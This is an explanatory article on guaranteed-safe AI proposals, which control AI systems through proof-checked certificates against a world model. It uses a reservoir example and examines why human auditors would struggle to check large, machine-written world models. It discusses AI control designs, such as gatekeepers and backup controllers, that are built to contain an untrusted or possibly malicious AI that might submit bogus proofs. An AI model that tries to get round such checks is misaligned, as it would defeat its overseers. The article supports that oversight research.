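# How guaranteed-safe AI proposals handle world models too large for humans to audit

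## What does a guaranteed-safe AI system guarantee?

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for controlling AI systems by mathematical proof. Such a system may act only when a separate program has established, from a formal model of the system's surroundings, that the action meets a written safety standard. The term comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and fifteen others. They include the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark and Sanjit Seshia, who works on formal verification (proving that hardware or software behaves as intended). Co-author Ben Goldhaber recalled in *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that several of them noticed how far their separate plans overlapped when they met at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety in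 November 2023.

The idea goes back to *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, which David Dalrymple posted under the screen name davidad in December 2022, and to *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), by Tegmark and Omohundro. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) then built a research programme on the idea, called Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its first director. The agency has since changed the programme's course.

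Proponents are dissatisfied with testing because it shows only how a system behaved on the inputs developers tried, and they have to assume that deployment will look similar. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. They would like AI to become as reliable as civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

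### The three components

A *world model* is a formal description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. Given a state of affairs and an action, it specifies what may happen next. Nora Ammann, also an author of the 2024 paper, explained on the podcast that engineers write or train this model separately, in order to judge the AI system against it. She distinguished it from the "world model" that a language model might have inside it. World models come in several grades, from a black-box simulator to a model with a proof that it follows from physics.

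A *safety specification* is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. It has to be written in the world model's terms, so "no person comes to harm" can become a formula only if the model includes people and some account of harm. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of the ARIA programme, gives an example in which there must be less than a one in 10,000 chance that someone comes to harm under the AI controller who would have been unharmed had the controller done nothing. One can prove some things about an AI system without a world model, for instance that small changes to an image never alter the label it assigns. Those proofs concern the relation between the system's inputs and outputs, whereas the proponents want proofs about what happens after the system produces an output.

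A *verifier* is the program that establishes that an output meets the specification relative to the world model. It provides a *certificate*, which is evidence, such as a proof, that other people and machines can check.

Definition 3.1 of the 2024 paper puts these parts together. A guaranteed-safe AI system is one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee from a world model, a specification and a verifier, under three conditions:

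1. The specification encodes the risks that society is willing to accept, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation.
2. The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the AI system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. This may be a proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that converges on the right answer as computation goes on.
3. The world model covers all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that matter to the specification. Where feasible it should *overapproximate* them, that is, allow more than can really happen and never less.

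An appendix restates the definition in symbols. A policy π (the AI system's way of behaving) takes the history of observations and actions and returns a probability distribution over the next action. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over what comes next. A specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each policy-model pair, and a verifier V computes or estimates that number. The system qualifies when V(π, m) lies in some permissible set of values.

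The modeller may know the odds of some events but not of others, so m includes a set of distributions. For events with unknown odds, the model only lists the possibilities, and the guarantee has to hold for every one of them. Uncertainty without known odds is called *Knightian uncertainty*.

### A reservoir

For example, an AI system might control the water level in a reservoir that can hold 100 units. The gates take an hour to respond to an order to open, so the reservoir must have room for whatever flows in during that hour. The safety specification is therefore that the current level plus the next hour's inflow must not exceed 100 units.

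The world model contains one substantive claim, that inflow is at most 8 units an hour. It assigns no probabilities to the values between 0 and 8, so the uncertainty is Knightian, and a certificate for a level L has to show that L + i ≤ 100 for every inflow i from 0 to 8. The largest inflow is the hardest case, so a level gets a certificate if and only if L + 8 ≤ 100, which means L is at most 92.

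### The gatekeeper

Dalrymple calls the working arrangement a *gatekeeper*. A powerful AI system, which nobody has to trust, proposes a single action, a plan, or a whole controller that is to run by itself for years. A certificate must accompany the proposal, and a checker tests the certificate against the world model and the specification. The proposal takes effect only if the certificate is valid, even if the proposal is harmless. For example, the AI system cannot hold the reservoir at 94 in a dry August, even if no rain is coming, because no proof from this model is available.

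AI also does much of the other work. In Dalrymple's plan, one group of adapted frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems available) helps experts write the world model and the specification. A second group searches for proofs. A training procedure then turns a frontier model into a neural network whose behaviour is comparatively easy to verify.

Verification can happen before or during deployment. Before deployment, the verifier examines a complete controller. Dalrymple contrasts this with an ordinary evaluation, in which testers ask a model a finite list of questions and count the unsafe answers. He asks for a proof that, for every member of an infinite family of plausible starting conditions, the probability of an unsafe course of events stays below a stated percentage.

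During deployment, the verifier checks each action as it comes up. One design that Dalrymple cites, the black-box simplex architecture, pairs the AI system with a backup controller simple enough for engineers to prove things about it. Before each action, the verifier must certify that the backup could still reach a safe state after the action. If the certification fails or does not finish in time, the backup takes over. It can do so safely because the previous check certified that it could reach a safe state from this point. The reservoir rule works the same way. The backup opens the gates, and a level of 92 or less leaves it the hour it needs.

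In both cases, the guarantee is independent of how the AI system was built. Dalrymple and colleagues say the system may remain uninterpretable. The guarantee still holds if the verifier can show from the world model that the system's output meets the specification.

### From the model to the world

A valid certificate establishes that an output meets the specification *in the world model*, but anyone who acts on the certificate wants to know whether the output is safe in the real world. The full argument for that conclusion, which needs two more premises, is as follows.

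1. *Certificate.* Every course of events that the world model allows after this output meets the specification.
2. *Coverage.* Every course of events that could really follow this output is, in the respects that matter to the specification, one that the world model allows.
3. *Adequacy.* Every course of events that meets the specification is acceptably safe.

It follows that the output is acceptably safe. The logic is sound, but the verifier supplies only the premise about the certificate. (Where the model contains probabilities, coverage means that the real probabilities lie within the set of distributions that the model allows.)

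Suppose the reservoir stands at 90. The certificate is the calculation 90 + 8 = 98. Coverage requires that no more than 8 units actually flow in over the next hour. Adequacy requires that a level of 100 or less is enough for safety. That would be false if, say, a town downstream could flood because the gates had opened too wide. The model only has to be right "in the respects that matter", so for this specification it can leave out fish and water temperature. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise say that a world model need not be complete, and that how much detail it needs depends on the specification and the use.

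The third condition of Definition 3.1 is coverage, so a system whose model leaves out a relevant effect fails the definition, whatever certificates it has. The symbolic version omits this condition. Its verifier, V(π, m), takes a policy and a model as inputs but not the world itself, since a program can only work on what somebody has written down or measured. Two systems can therefore have equally valid certificates even if one has an accurate model and the other a badly mistaken one.

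Dalrymple and colleagues quantify how the guarantee weakens when coverage is uncertain. Suppose there is reason to believe that the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the specification covers n steps. Then a proof that the system always satisfies the specification in the model justifies a belief of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that it will do so in reality. For the reservoir, where a step is an hour, a one in 10,000 chance per hour that the inflow limit fails gives about 42 per cent for a full year of 8,760 hours. To get 99 per cent for the year, the hourly chance would have to be about one in 870,000. These are lower limits, and the true chance of a safe year may be much higher, because an inflow above 8 does no harm when the reservoir is half empty. The value of ε has to come from outside the proof.

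### Why nobody has to understand the proof

Because of how formal proofs work, the length of the proof is not the weak point, even though the proof for an ambitious system could run to millions of lines.

A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which either is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by one of a few fixed rules. A program can check the proof by confirming that each step correctly applies the rule it cites. The check doesn't depend on what the statements mean or on the strategy behind them. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of Metamath, a system for formal mathematics whose checker is 300 lines of Python. The checker's running time is proportional to the length of the proof.

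Finding a proof is harder than checking one, because the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with their length. With two choices at each place, there are about a trillion strings of length 40. A prover that can split the task into two halves of length 20 has only about two million to consider, but such a split is not always possible. Proponents want AI to do this search. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. A level 9 verifier produces a sound bound on the probability of failure, which may be a proof that the probability is zero in the model. Level 10 also requires the proof to be short enough for humans to read, understand and check. They consider level 9 enough for formal proofs, because people need to understand the checker but not the proof or the AI system.

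The source of a proof does not matter, because a malicious system cannot prove a false theorem, and the checker rejects any bogus proof it submits. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore let AI write the code and the proof, but not the checker. Dalrymple wants the checker itself to have a formal proof of correctness. He also extends the principle from proofs to anything that lets a simple algorithm confirm an answer that was hard to find. One example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls along every path a system can take and so shows that the system settles down. When a system is too complicated to analyse by hand, engineers can train a neural network to serve as its Lyapunov function, and a small program then only has to confirm that the quantity falls.

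No program of this kind exists for coverage. A proof checker only compares symbols, and its input contains everything it needs. The claim that inflow never exceeds 8 units depends on snowmelt, the ground upstream and rain, including rain that has not fallen yet. A program can compare the claim with another description, such as a table of past inflows or a second model of the river, but someone then needs reasons to believe that description and to expect it to hold for the next hour.

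Dalrymple accepts this. He writes that the mathematical models are the "root of trust" for the certification, so teams of humans must audit them, and the modelling language must be understandable to humans. Ammann, who wrote the 2026 version of *Safeguarded AI* as the programme's new director, expects the burden to shift further towards human auditing as machines take over the search for proofs. The *trust base* (everything that must be right for a certificate to imply safety in the world) then concentrates in the specifications and the surrounding assumptions, which people need to understand and examine carefully. In the reservoir example, they need to examine one number, 8, and a hydrologist who knows the river can judge whether it is right.

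## Why would the world model become too large for humans to audit?

The reservoir's world model can be a single number because the specification concerns only the water level over one hour. Proponents want guarantees for much wider tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues give the examples of an agent that designs ways to stabilise the climate without damaging ecosystems and a medical agent that diagnoses patients and recommends treatment. The climate agent needs a model of how the climate responds to every intervention it might propose, and the medical agent needs a model of the human body and the outside causes of disease. No single expert could say whether either model is right.

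### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of obtaining a world model from 0 to 5, by how much safety each would give if it worked. Several levels use *probabilistic causal models*, which describe how quantities influence each other and with what probabilities. Level 4 uses *sound abstractions*, simplified models that still allow everything the detailed laws allow. The right-hand column applies each level to the reservoir.

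| Level | World model | At the reservoir |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the design | A controller trained on past seasons, with no separate claim about inflow |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts inflow from the weather, for reasons nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to particular human-made models | A program that proposes many accounts of how rain becomes inflow; testers check that it takes the published ones seriously |
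| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that experts have audited in full | A model of the river that hydrologists have read and approved from end to end |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | A model of the river with a proof that it allows every inflow that physics allows |
| 5 | None; the specification has to hold in every possible world | No limit on inflow, so no water level gets a certificate |

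The paper sorts these levels into those that belong to the guaranteed-safe family, those that may qualify or come close, and those that give no high-assurance guarantee. Level 0 cannot qualify, because the verifier has nothing to check an output against. Definition 3.1 matters for the levels in between because it requires coverage but never mentions an audit. Elsewhere the paper says that a model should "ideally" be interpretable, and that people should be able to audit its relevant parts or monitor them during use. A model that nobody has read could therefore satisfy the definition without anyone being able to tell that it did.

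Dalrymple and colleagues say that a model written by language models could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it. A level 2 model can therefore reach level 3 without being changed, but only if experts can and do read all of it.

One system may also model different things at different levels. The authors suggest modelling sensors at level 5 and accept that nobody could apply the same rigour to social phenomena. A specification that mentions harm to people will then depend on the less rigorous parts of the model.

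### Where handwritten models run out

Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, where they know the surroundings or can control them. Scientists do the same for epidemics and particle physics. Dalrymple and colleagues think writing models by hand is probably the best way to understand their assumptions and the limits within which those assumptions hold. But they say hand-written models may not be accurate enough for AI systems that deal directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems, and that machines must learn or generate the models in those cases.

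They also concede that many specifications need a model of human behaviour, and that it is "dubious" to assume such a model could be both interpretable and highly accurate. A program that predicted people that well would itself be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability. They conclude that interpretability and accuracy may sometimes fundamentally conflict. To get around this, they have the model list what a person might do without predicting what the person will do.

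Kolly and Segerie explain the early plan in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), which Dalrymple proofread. They convey the intended size of the world model by comparing it to a combination of Google Earth, the crime game GTA 4 and the spaceflight simulator Kerbal Space Program. It would span many scales, with different scientific laws at each. The model would need the laws of chemistry for a robot doing a chemistry experiment in a room, in case of an explosion, but generally not for a robot sweeping the same room. To extract the necessary science, AI systems would read about two million papers, only a handful of which would contain crucial information. Humans would then verify the result line by line.

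### How machines would build the model

Dalrymple and colleagues describe two main methods. In the first, language models write *probabilistic programs*, which make random draws so that each run gives one possible course of events. A program for the reservoir might draw an hour's rainfall, work out how much soaks into the ground, add snowmelt and output the inflow. Thousands of runs would give a distribution of inflows. The researchers expect such programs to be fairly readable if the language models learned from human-written code. Developers could also encourage readability by translating the programs into ordinary language and back. The researchers expect accuracy to be the main difficulty.

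Kolly and Segerie describe one way to train a language model for this work, using PRISM, an existing language for modelling systems with random behaviour. Developers have the language model describe each of a large collection of PRISM models in English. They then train it to produce each PRISM model from its description, so that it learns to turn English into PRISM.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that an AI agent get new world models while it works. When the agent reaches unfamiliar surroundings, a language model writes a PRISM program from the agent's observations. A verifier checks the program against the specification and may return counterexamples, which the language model uses to revise the program. The agent then acts, collects new observations and starts again. For example, a warehouse delivery robot might go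 through this loop when it finds a corridor blocked. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments. No person reads the program in any of the five steps, and adding human review would be hard because the agent is meant to adapt after a few interactions.

The second method infers theories from data. Bayes' rule gives each candidate theory T a probability in light of the data D:

P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × P(T)

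A theory gains probability if it was plausible beforehand and predicted the data well. Nobody can calculate this probability for every possible theory, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approximations. One is to train a neural network to generate theories roughly in proportion to their probabilities. Another is sequential Monte Carlo, which keeps a population of candidate theories and shifts weight towards those that fit each new observation. Both should approach the true probabilities as developers use more computation.

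With this method, a single theory of the river might fit on a page, but the network could produce millions of others for an auditor to read. How often it produces each one depends on numerical weights that a hydrologist could not interpret. The paper suggests favouring theories that stay almost the same when translated into ordinary language and back. Each theory would then be easier to inspect, but there would still be far too many to inspect them all.

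### What machines have built so far

Most recent work on program-like world models concerns games, and *Code World Model* (2026) briefly reviews it. In WorldCoder, a language model writes a Python program and corrects it while exploring the environment. Lehrach and colleagues had a language model write out a game's legal moves, state changes, observations, rewards and ending conditions, for a separate planning program to use. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) successfully repeated their approach on tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, but found that a model's accuracy on randomly chosen moves does not show that it is good enough to play with.

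*PoE-World* (2025) reports programs of more than 4,000 lines from experiments on the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Earlier systems searched for one large program that described everything and struggled with anything more complex than a simple grid. PoE-World combines many small programs and learns how much weight to give each. Its models also worked on new levels of the games without further training. *One Life to Learn* (2025) studies an agent that has to work out the rules of an environment with random events from a single episode, without rewards or instructions.

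In *Mind-Studio*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model write one complete Python program for each of four Atari games. They gave it recorded play and a file describing the game's objects, actions and fixed layout. To test a program, they held down one action for 8 frames, about an eighth of a second, and checked whether the program predicted the player's position to the exact pixel. In Montezuma's Revenge, it did so for 48.7 per cent of the actions that a planner chose, compared with 0.3 per cent for PoE-World. This comparison may be unfair to PoE-World, because its own planner was too slow for the experiment and Dong and colleagues used their planner to test its predictions. PoE-World did better than Mind-Studio in one of their tests on another game, Alien.

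These programs are short enough to audit, since a patient reader could get through 4,000 lines in a day or two. However, an Atari game is a program of a few kilobytes that people wrote, so a correct and fairly short model of it must exist. Nobody knows whether the same is true of an economy or a human body. The method also has to start over for each environment. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes world models written as code as verifiable and reusable but built for one environment at a time. According to the survey, models that represent the dynamics in a neural network have high fidelity but are hard to verify. Dalrymple and colleagues fear much the same trade-off for human behaviour.

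### Three ways an audit can fail

**The model is too long for one person to read.** A reviewer who reads 500 lines an hour for 1,800 hours a year would need about 1,100 years to read a billion lines once. A large organisation could still do it by dividing the work among enough people. davidad made this point in defence of long formal specifications, writing that at least three people had reviewed every one of the several billion lines in Google's codebase. More money can therefore partly solve the problem of length, at least while people can read the model faster than machines rewrite it.

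**Its concepts have no human counterpart.** Even a very short model can have this problem. Suppose a learned model of a river predicts inflow from a single quantity that mixes soil moisture, air pressure two valleys away and the date, in proportions no hydrologist would have chosen. The formula fits on one line and has worked for ten years. Hydrologists can read it, but they can't tell from what they know about rivers whether it will still work next spring. More reviewers would not help, because none of them has the relevant knowledge.

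The notation could also be an obstacle. Dalrymple's early plan used infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of Knightian uncertainty. Kolly and Segerie report a claim by Vanessa Kosoy, who helped develop the theory, that only three people in the world fully understood the writings that set it out. A hydrologist who knew a river thoroughly might still be unable to read a model of it written in this notation. Better software could help a lot. Kolly and Segerie mention AlgebraicJulia, which is designed to make similarly abstract mathematics usable by non-mathematicians.

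**Nobody would understand the whole model, even though someone would understand each part.** The early plan was for people and machines to build the model from patches, each small enough for one expert in the field to understand fully. A version-control system would record who had reviewed each patch and where reviewers deferred to one another.

Suppose a hydrologist approves the patch for the reservoir, which puts inflow from rain and snowmelt at no more than 8 units an hour. An electrical engineer approves another patch for a power station upstream, which covers how the station can release 3 units of stored water an hour when electricity demand is high and how this affects the power grid. Both patches are right about their own subjects, but the model's maximum inflow is 8 units when the real maximum is 11, because neither expert was responsible for checking where the station's water goes.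 A model with 1,000 patches has 499,500 pairs that could interact in this way, not counting groups of three.

Interactions between rules already complicate world models of Atari games. Dong and colleagues note that movement, collisions, enemies and the reappearance of objects often affect the same spot on the screen, so their programs need an explicit priority order for the rules. In PoE-World, reading every small program is not enough to know what the model predicts, because its predictions also depend on the weights that combine the programs.

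### The Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis

David "davidad" Dalrymple anticipated part of this problem in a 2022 post. The first hypothesis it relies on, the *Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis*, holds that developers could feasibly train a world model that describes enough of the world, accurately enough, to end the "acute risk period", the time during which dangerous AI threatens catastrophe. The model would also be "fully understood by a collection of humans", in the sense that people understand existing science. Dalrymple called the hypothesis speculative, but found it much more plausible than extracting what a fully trained AI system knows from the system itself. In 2024 he marked the post as largely outdated and referred readers to his ARIA thesis, which still relies on human auditors.

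A world model too long for any one person to read could still be checked in parts, as science is. No one has read all of chemistry, but people rely on it because different chemists have checked each part. Dalrymple wanted AI "modellers" to write most of the model, leaving humans with something like code review.

The hypothesis assumes that a model in terms people can understand will be accurate enough for the job, so foreign concepts will not be needed. Dalrymple was optimistic because the modellers would draw on human ideas and because he hoped that the world has natural abstractions, concepts that humans and machines would both arrive at. But he also listed the gaps between human and machine-learned concepts as a subject for research, so he did not consider the matter settled.

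The hypothesis helps least with the problem of connections, because science has the same problem. A group of people can understand every part of a subject even if none of them has considered how two distant parts interact. Scientists and engineers often discover such interactions when something breaks, and then correct the theory. A guaranteed-safe system is supposed to have its certificate before it acts, so its auditors would have to find these interactions beforehand.

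Dalrymple also thought that if any of his hypotheses were false, people would find out before deployment, and the result would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". That is plausible when the problem is length or foreign concepts, since reviewers know when they haven't finished reading or don't understand the text. It is much less plausible when the problem is a missing connection, because the hydrologist and the electrical engineer would both truthfully report that they had understood and approved everything they were shown.

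### Could anyone build an adequate model?

This assumes that an adequate model is possible, which people dispute. Kolly and Segerie report that Dalrymple expected the world model to be one of humanity's most significant science projects, yet cheaper than the Large Hadron Collider. One commenter on their post found this very implausible and doubted that the plan could provide even a provably safe robot factory. Another asked about a much smaller guarantee, that a screen correctly shows which program is running on a computer. A program could falsify the display through an undiscovered software flaw, so the commenter asked whether the world model would have to contain every such flaw, or whether all the computer's hardware and software would need formal proofs.

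Part of the dispute is about how much physics the model must cover. Kolly and Segerie say that it only has to cover quantum chemistry and the levels above it, because an AI system that passed the checks would be too cautious to interfere with particle physics experiments. But even quantum chemistry is very hard to simulate. When they wrote, simulations could not reliably predict whether a material would be a superconductor, and simulating the quantum motion of the atomic nuclei in a cube one nanometre wide could take hundreds of processor cores several days. Chemists therefore use approximations that ignore small effects. If a powerful AI system designed a tiny machine that depended on one of those effects, a model that used these approximations would be wrong about the proposal that most needed checking.

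A prediction needs *initial conditions*, a description of how things stand at the start, even if the model's laws are perfect. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this in a footnote. Whether a molecule is toxic to humans depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics, so modellers have to infer them from data and allow for uncertainty. The data can be very hard to get. In 2024, researchers at Google and Harvard published a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The map took up 1.4 petabytes, and people still had to correct it by hand.

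The best reply to these objections is that the world model does not have to predict as well as the AI system it is used to check. It only has to be right in the respects that matter to the specification, and only for outputs that the AI system might produce. Dalrymple and colleagues add that its predictions need not be precise. Engineers can show that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given strength without modelling the climate, and cryptographers prove properties of a protocol without modelling its users. Similarly, a good model of the human body could support proofs about the drugs that an AI system designs, even if the model leaves out much of what the system has learned.

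How much the world model must cover depends on the specification, as two DNA proposals in the 2024 paper show. The first is a synthesis machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If its specification lists the forbidden sequences, the model needs to cover the machine and the list but very little biology. The second is an agent that verifies, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. That risk is a single quantity, but it depends on how molecules cause disease, how bodies react and what people might do with the product. Predicting it could be nearly as hard as predicting everything it depends on.

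Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. In a model of a billion lines, though, the assumptions are explicit only to someone who can find them. They further argue that the most worrying AI systems are assumed to be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, and that a world predictable enough for such plans should be predictable enough to model accurately. This is a fair answer to the objection that the world is too chaotic to model at all. But the plans might rely on predictions from a neural network that nobody can interpret, so the argument gives no reason to expect a world model that people could read.

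## Who is supposed to check the model, and how well can they do it?

Proponents want machines to write most of the world model and people to approve it. In the comments under his 2022 post, davidad addressed the worry that a useful neural network will always be larger than anyone's understanding of it. He replied that whatever the machines learn should pass through human understanding before it can have large effects on the world. People would keep the parts they understood and discard the rest, even if some of it was true. He thought this was feasible for world models but not for an AI system's behaviour, because even in a world as simple as the game of Go, the best play can be much better than anything people understand.

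This filter works only if reviewers understand the rules they approve. Otherwise, the machines' mistakes go into the model and from there into the certificates.

### The review workflow

davidad's post and both versions of *Safeguarded AI* contain roughly the same procedure. At the reservoir, it might go like this:

1. An AI "modeller" drafts a piece of the model. Dalrymple wants such systems to draw on spreadsheets, engineering drawings, sensor records and scientific papers. Here the modeller goes through thirty years of river measurements and proposes the rule that inflow never exceeds 8 units an hour.
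2. A hydrologist reviews the draft as a software engineer reviews a colleague's code, by reading it and commenting in ordinary language. She might ask whether the measurements include a flood that she remembers, and the modeller then answers her or revises the rule. Dalrymple would also allow AI systems to hold such discussions with each other.
3. A version-control system records the change and its review status, including which reviewers deferred to someone else and where they agreed to disagree. Ammann also wants it to keep abandoned drafts, so that a later auditor can see what the modellers tried.
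4. Other AI services search for courses of events that the model allows but that people would find very surprising. When they find one, either the reviewers learn something about the river or they have discovered an error.
5. The safety specification uses the model's vocabulary, so its authors have to adapt it whenever the model changes. Further AI services look for outcomes that satisfy the specification but that people would strongly disapprove of.

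The search for surprising events might catch errors that nobody would find by reading one patch at a time. For example, neither the hydrologist's patch nor the electrical engineer's includes the flow of water from the upstream power station into the reservoir. The search could find an hour when the station releases 3 units of water but the level doesn't rise anywhere, and any reviewer who saw that would notice that water was missing.

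An automatic consistency check would probably miss the same error. Ammann wants the database to identify the constraint that a conflicting change violates, but here one patch just leaves something out, so the two patches do not conflict. She also thinks verifiers of scientific models, such as those of ecosystems or the economy, may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. Omissions like this one would then be a serious problem.

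The search can only find events that the model allows. A model fails to cover the world when it rules out something that can really happen. Suppose the modeller never considered that ice can block the river in winter and then give way, releasing several hours of flow at once. The model contains no such flood, so no search of it will find one, and the events it does find may all look normal. To find this gap, someone has to start from the world and think of an ice dam. Checking whether the model allows one is then easy to automate, but nothing guarantees that any person or machine will think of ice dams. Ammann would like the programme to develop, among other things, tools that reveal hidden assumptions.

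### Tools for the auditors

In February 2025, ARIA offered £14.2 million to three to six teams to build the version-control database and the interfaces through which people would write and audit models. When Ammann revised the programme, she moved a further £18 million, originally set aside for machine learning, into broadly similar tools. She says that AI agents can now produce more in an hour than a team of programmers once did in months, and that people's ability to verify this output has not kept up.

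She hopes a small human team will be able to steer, audit and trust the work of a much larger fleet of AI agents. The team could not read everything the agents write, so the tools would direct reviewers to the parts that most need attention, show where particular choices came from, and present edge cases and counterexamples.

It is less clear how anyone would know whether the tools worked. Under ARIA's call for proposals, the interfaces' success depends on how other researchers in the programme rate their relevance, usefulness and performance. Such reviews are a sensible way to find out whether people like a tool, but reviewers cannot report errors they failed to notice. To measure how often auditors miss errors, researchers could plant known errors in a world model and count how many the auditors find.

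Writing about models of crime and social outcomes, Dalrymple concedes in a footnote that even a fully transparent model has numbers that somebody must set, and that both these numbers and the model's structure can encode bias in ways that are hard to notice. The same could happen at the reservoir if, for instance, the limit of 8 were based on readings from gauges that tended to fail during storms. The hydrologist would see a plausible number and no sign that storm data was missing.

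### Google's codebase as a precedent

One objection is that people judge formal statements badly even when they are only a few hundred lines long. In response, davidad pointed to Google's thoroughly reviewed codebase, which he called highly reliable.

The example shows that an organisation can get billions of lines read, but review is only one reason Google's code works. Google also runs the code, and engineers fix the lines at fault when programs crash in testing or users complain, so the process can work even if reviewers miss many errors. As a hypothetical illustration, if a billion lines start with one error per thousand lines, and three reviewers each independently miss 30 per cent of the errors, together they would find more than 97 per cent of the million errors and still leave 27,000. A software company can tolerate that if the remaining errors show up in use and it can repair them.

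Many errors in a world model would show up in use too, because people can compare the model's everyday predictions with what happens. But the parts that matter most for safety often concern rare events. If the chance of an inflow above 8 units is one in 200 each year, there is a 95 per cent chance that ten years of operation will pass without one. Engineers can switch off a server to test how their software copes with the failure, but they can't cause a flood to test a world model. A world model of rare disasters would therefore have to rely on review for much of the reliability that Google's code gets from use.

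Ammann's example of successful formal verification also involved systems that people could run. In HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, red teams (experts who try to break into a system) attacked formally verified software on real machines, including a manned helicopter. The verified components, including the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system), withstood the attacks. Under ARIA's cybersecurity funding, developers must state their assumptions about attackers clearly, and a central red team likewise stress-tests each verified system.

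This is probably the best form of independent audit proposed for guaranteed-safe AI, but it depends on having something to attack. A red team can repeatedly try to break into a computer and see at once whether it succeeded. Auditors of a model of how an economy responds to a shock would have to rely much more on reading the model.

### How well people read formal statements

Many researchers have assumed that people can use formal statements to check a system, because such statements have exact meanings. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) looked for evidence that people can. They found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could easily interpret specifications in temporal logic, a family of formal languages for describing the order and timing of events. No paper had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors.

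They then tested it themselves with 62 adults, 13 of whom counted as familiar with formal methods. Each participant judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue player had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into any of the stationary red players. A few conditions in signal temporal logic restricted the blue player's route, for example by requiring the player to be in a certain area between two given times. Participants had to say whether every permitted route would win, whether some permitted route could lose, or whether no route could meet the conditions at all.

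On average, they were right 45 per cent of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent.

The pattern of errors is more worrying than the average. Participants usually recognized valid specifications, but when a specification allowed the blue player to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning route and stopped when they found it. A safety auditor who did this could miss failures, because finding one safe outcome doesn't rule out unsafe ones.

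Participants saw some cases as a raw formula, some in indented English and some as a decision tree, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats. They tended to prefer the English version, which is a reason not to judge an auditing tool by how much its users like it. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better than the rest, but they were equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

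In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve on this by making people show their work. Their 55 participants each judged ten specifications for a similar game, this time with only two possible answers, so guessing would have given 50 per cent. One group simply answered, and was right 62 per cent of the time. Two other groups had to draw three winning routes before calling a specification valid, or one losing route before calling it invalid. For one of these groups, a program also checked that the routes obeyed the specification. These two groups scored 66 and 67 per cent, which was not a significant improvement.

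Participants in this experiment had to find the losing routes themselves, whereas in davidad's workflow a machine would look for them. A program could easily have searched this small grid for a losing route, and most people would presumably have recognised a loss when they saw one. The results are therefore strong evidence against relying on unaided reading, but much weaker evidence against the whole workflow.

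*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested people who had already encountered linear temporal logic, another widely used language of this kind. The project began after two of the team attended a talk in which a roboticist made a mistake while introducing the logic, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. In the study, students and researchers translated short formulas into English and short English sentences into formulas. Most of the researchers worked on formal methods or verification.

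| Participants | Wrong translations into English | Wrong translations into logic |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students (2021) | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers (2021) | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students (2022) | 24% | 47% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out the word "always". In this logic, "the level is at most 100" applies only to the first moment, so a specification for the reservoir has to be "always, the level is at most 100". A proof of the shorter statement would be valid, but it wouldn't show that the level stays within the limit after the first moment.

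Auditors mostly read, which people are better at, but misreadings could also be dangerous. "The gates stay open until the level falls below 80" sounds like an instruction, but in linear temporal logic it also asserts that the level *will* fall below 80 at some point. About half of the 2021 students and nine of the 11 students in 2022 got this meaning of "until" wrong at least once. A hydrologist who made the same mistake could approve a world model that rules out a flood in which the level never falls below 80.

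Siu and colleagues also describe earlier experiments with computer scientists trained in Z, a language for specifying software. When a specification referred to real things, these experts tended to reason informally about those things instead of following the logic. This could cause particular trouble in a world model, which is entirely about real things. A hydrologist is valuable because she knows the river, but that knowledge might lead her to misread a formula. She has to work out what the formula literally means before she compares it with what she knows.

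These error rates should not be taken as predictions of how professional auditors would perform. The two games were artificial, most of the players had no relevant training, and nobody was responsible for a real reservoir. Siu and colleagues decline to apply their numbers to real-world robot validation for similar reasons. But the games may also have been easier than a real audit. Participants had everything they needed in front of them, the longest specification in either game had 97 symbols, and, at least in the first study, half of the specifications they checked were faulty. Where faults are rarer, an auditor who approves a hundred good patches in a row may find it harder to stay suspicious of the next one.

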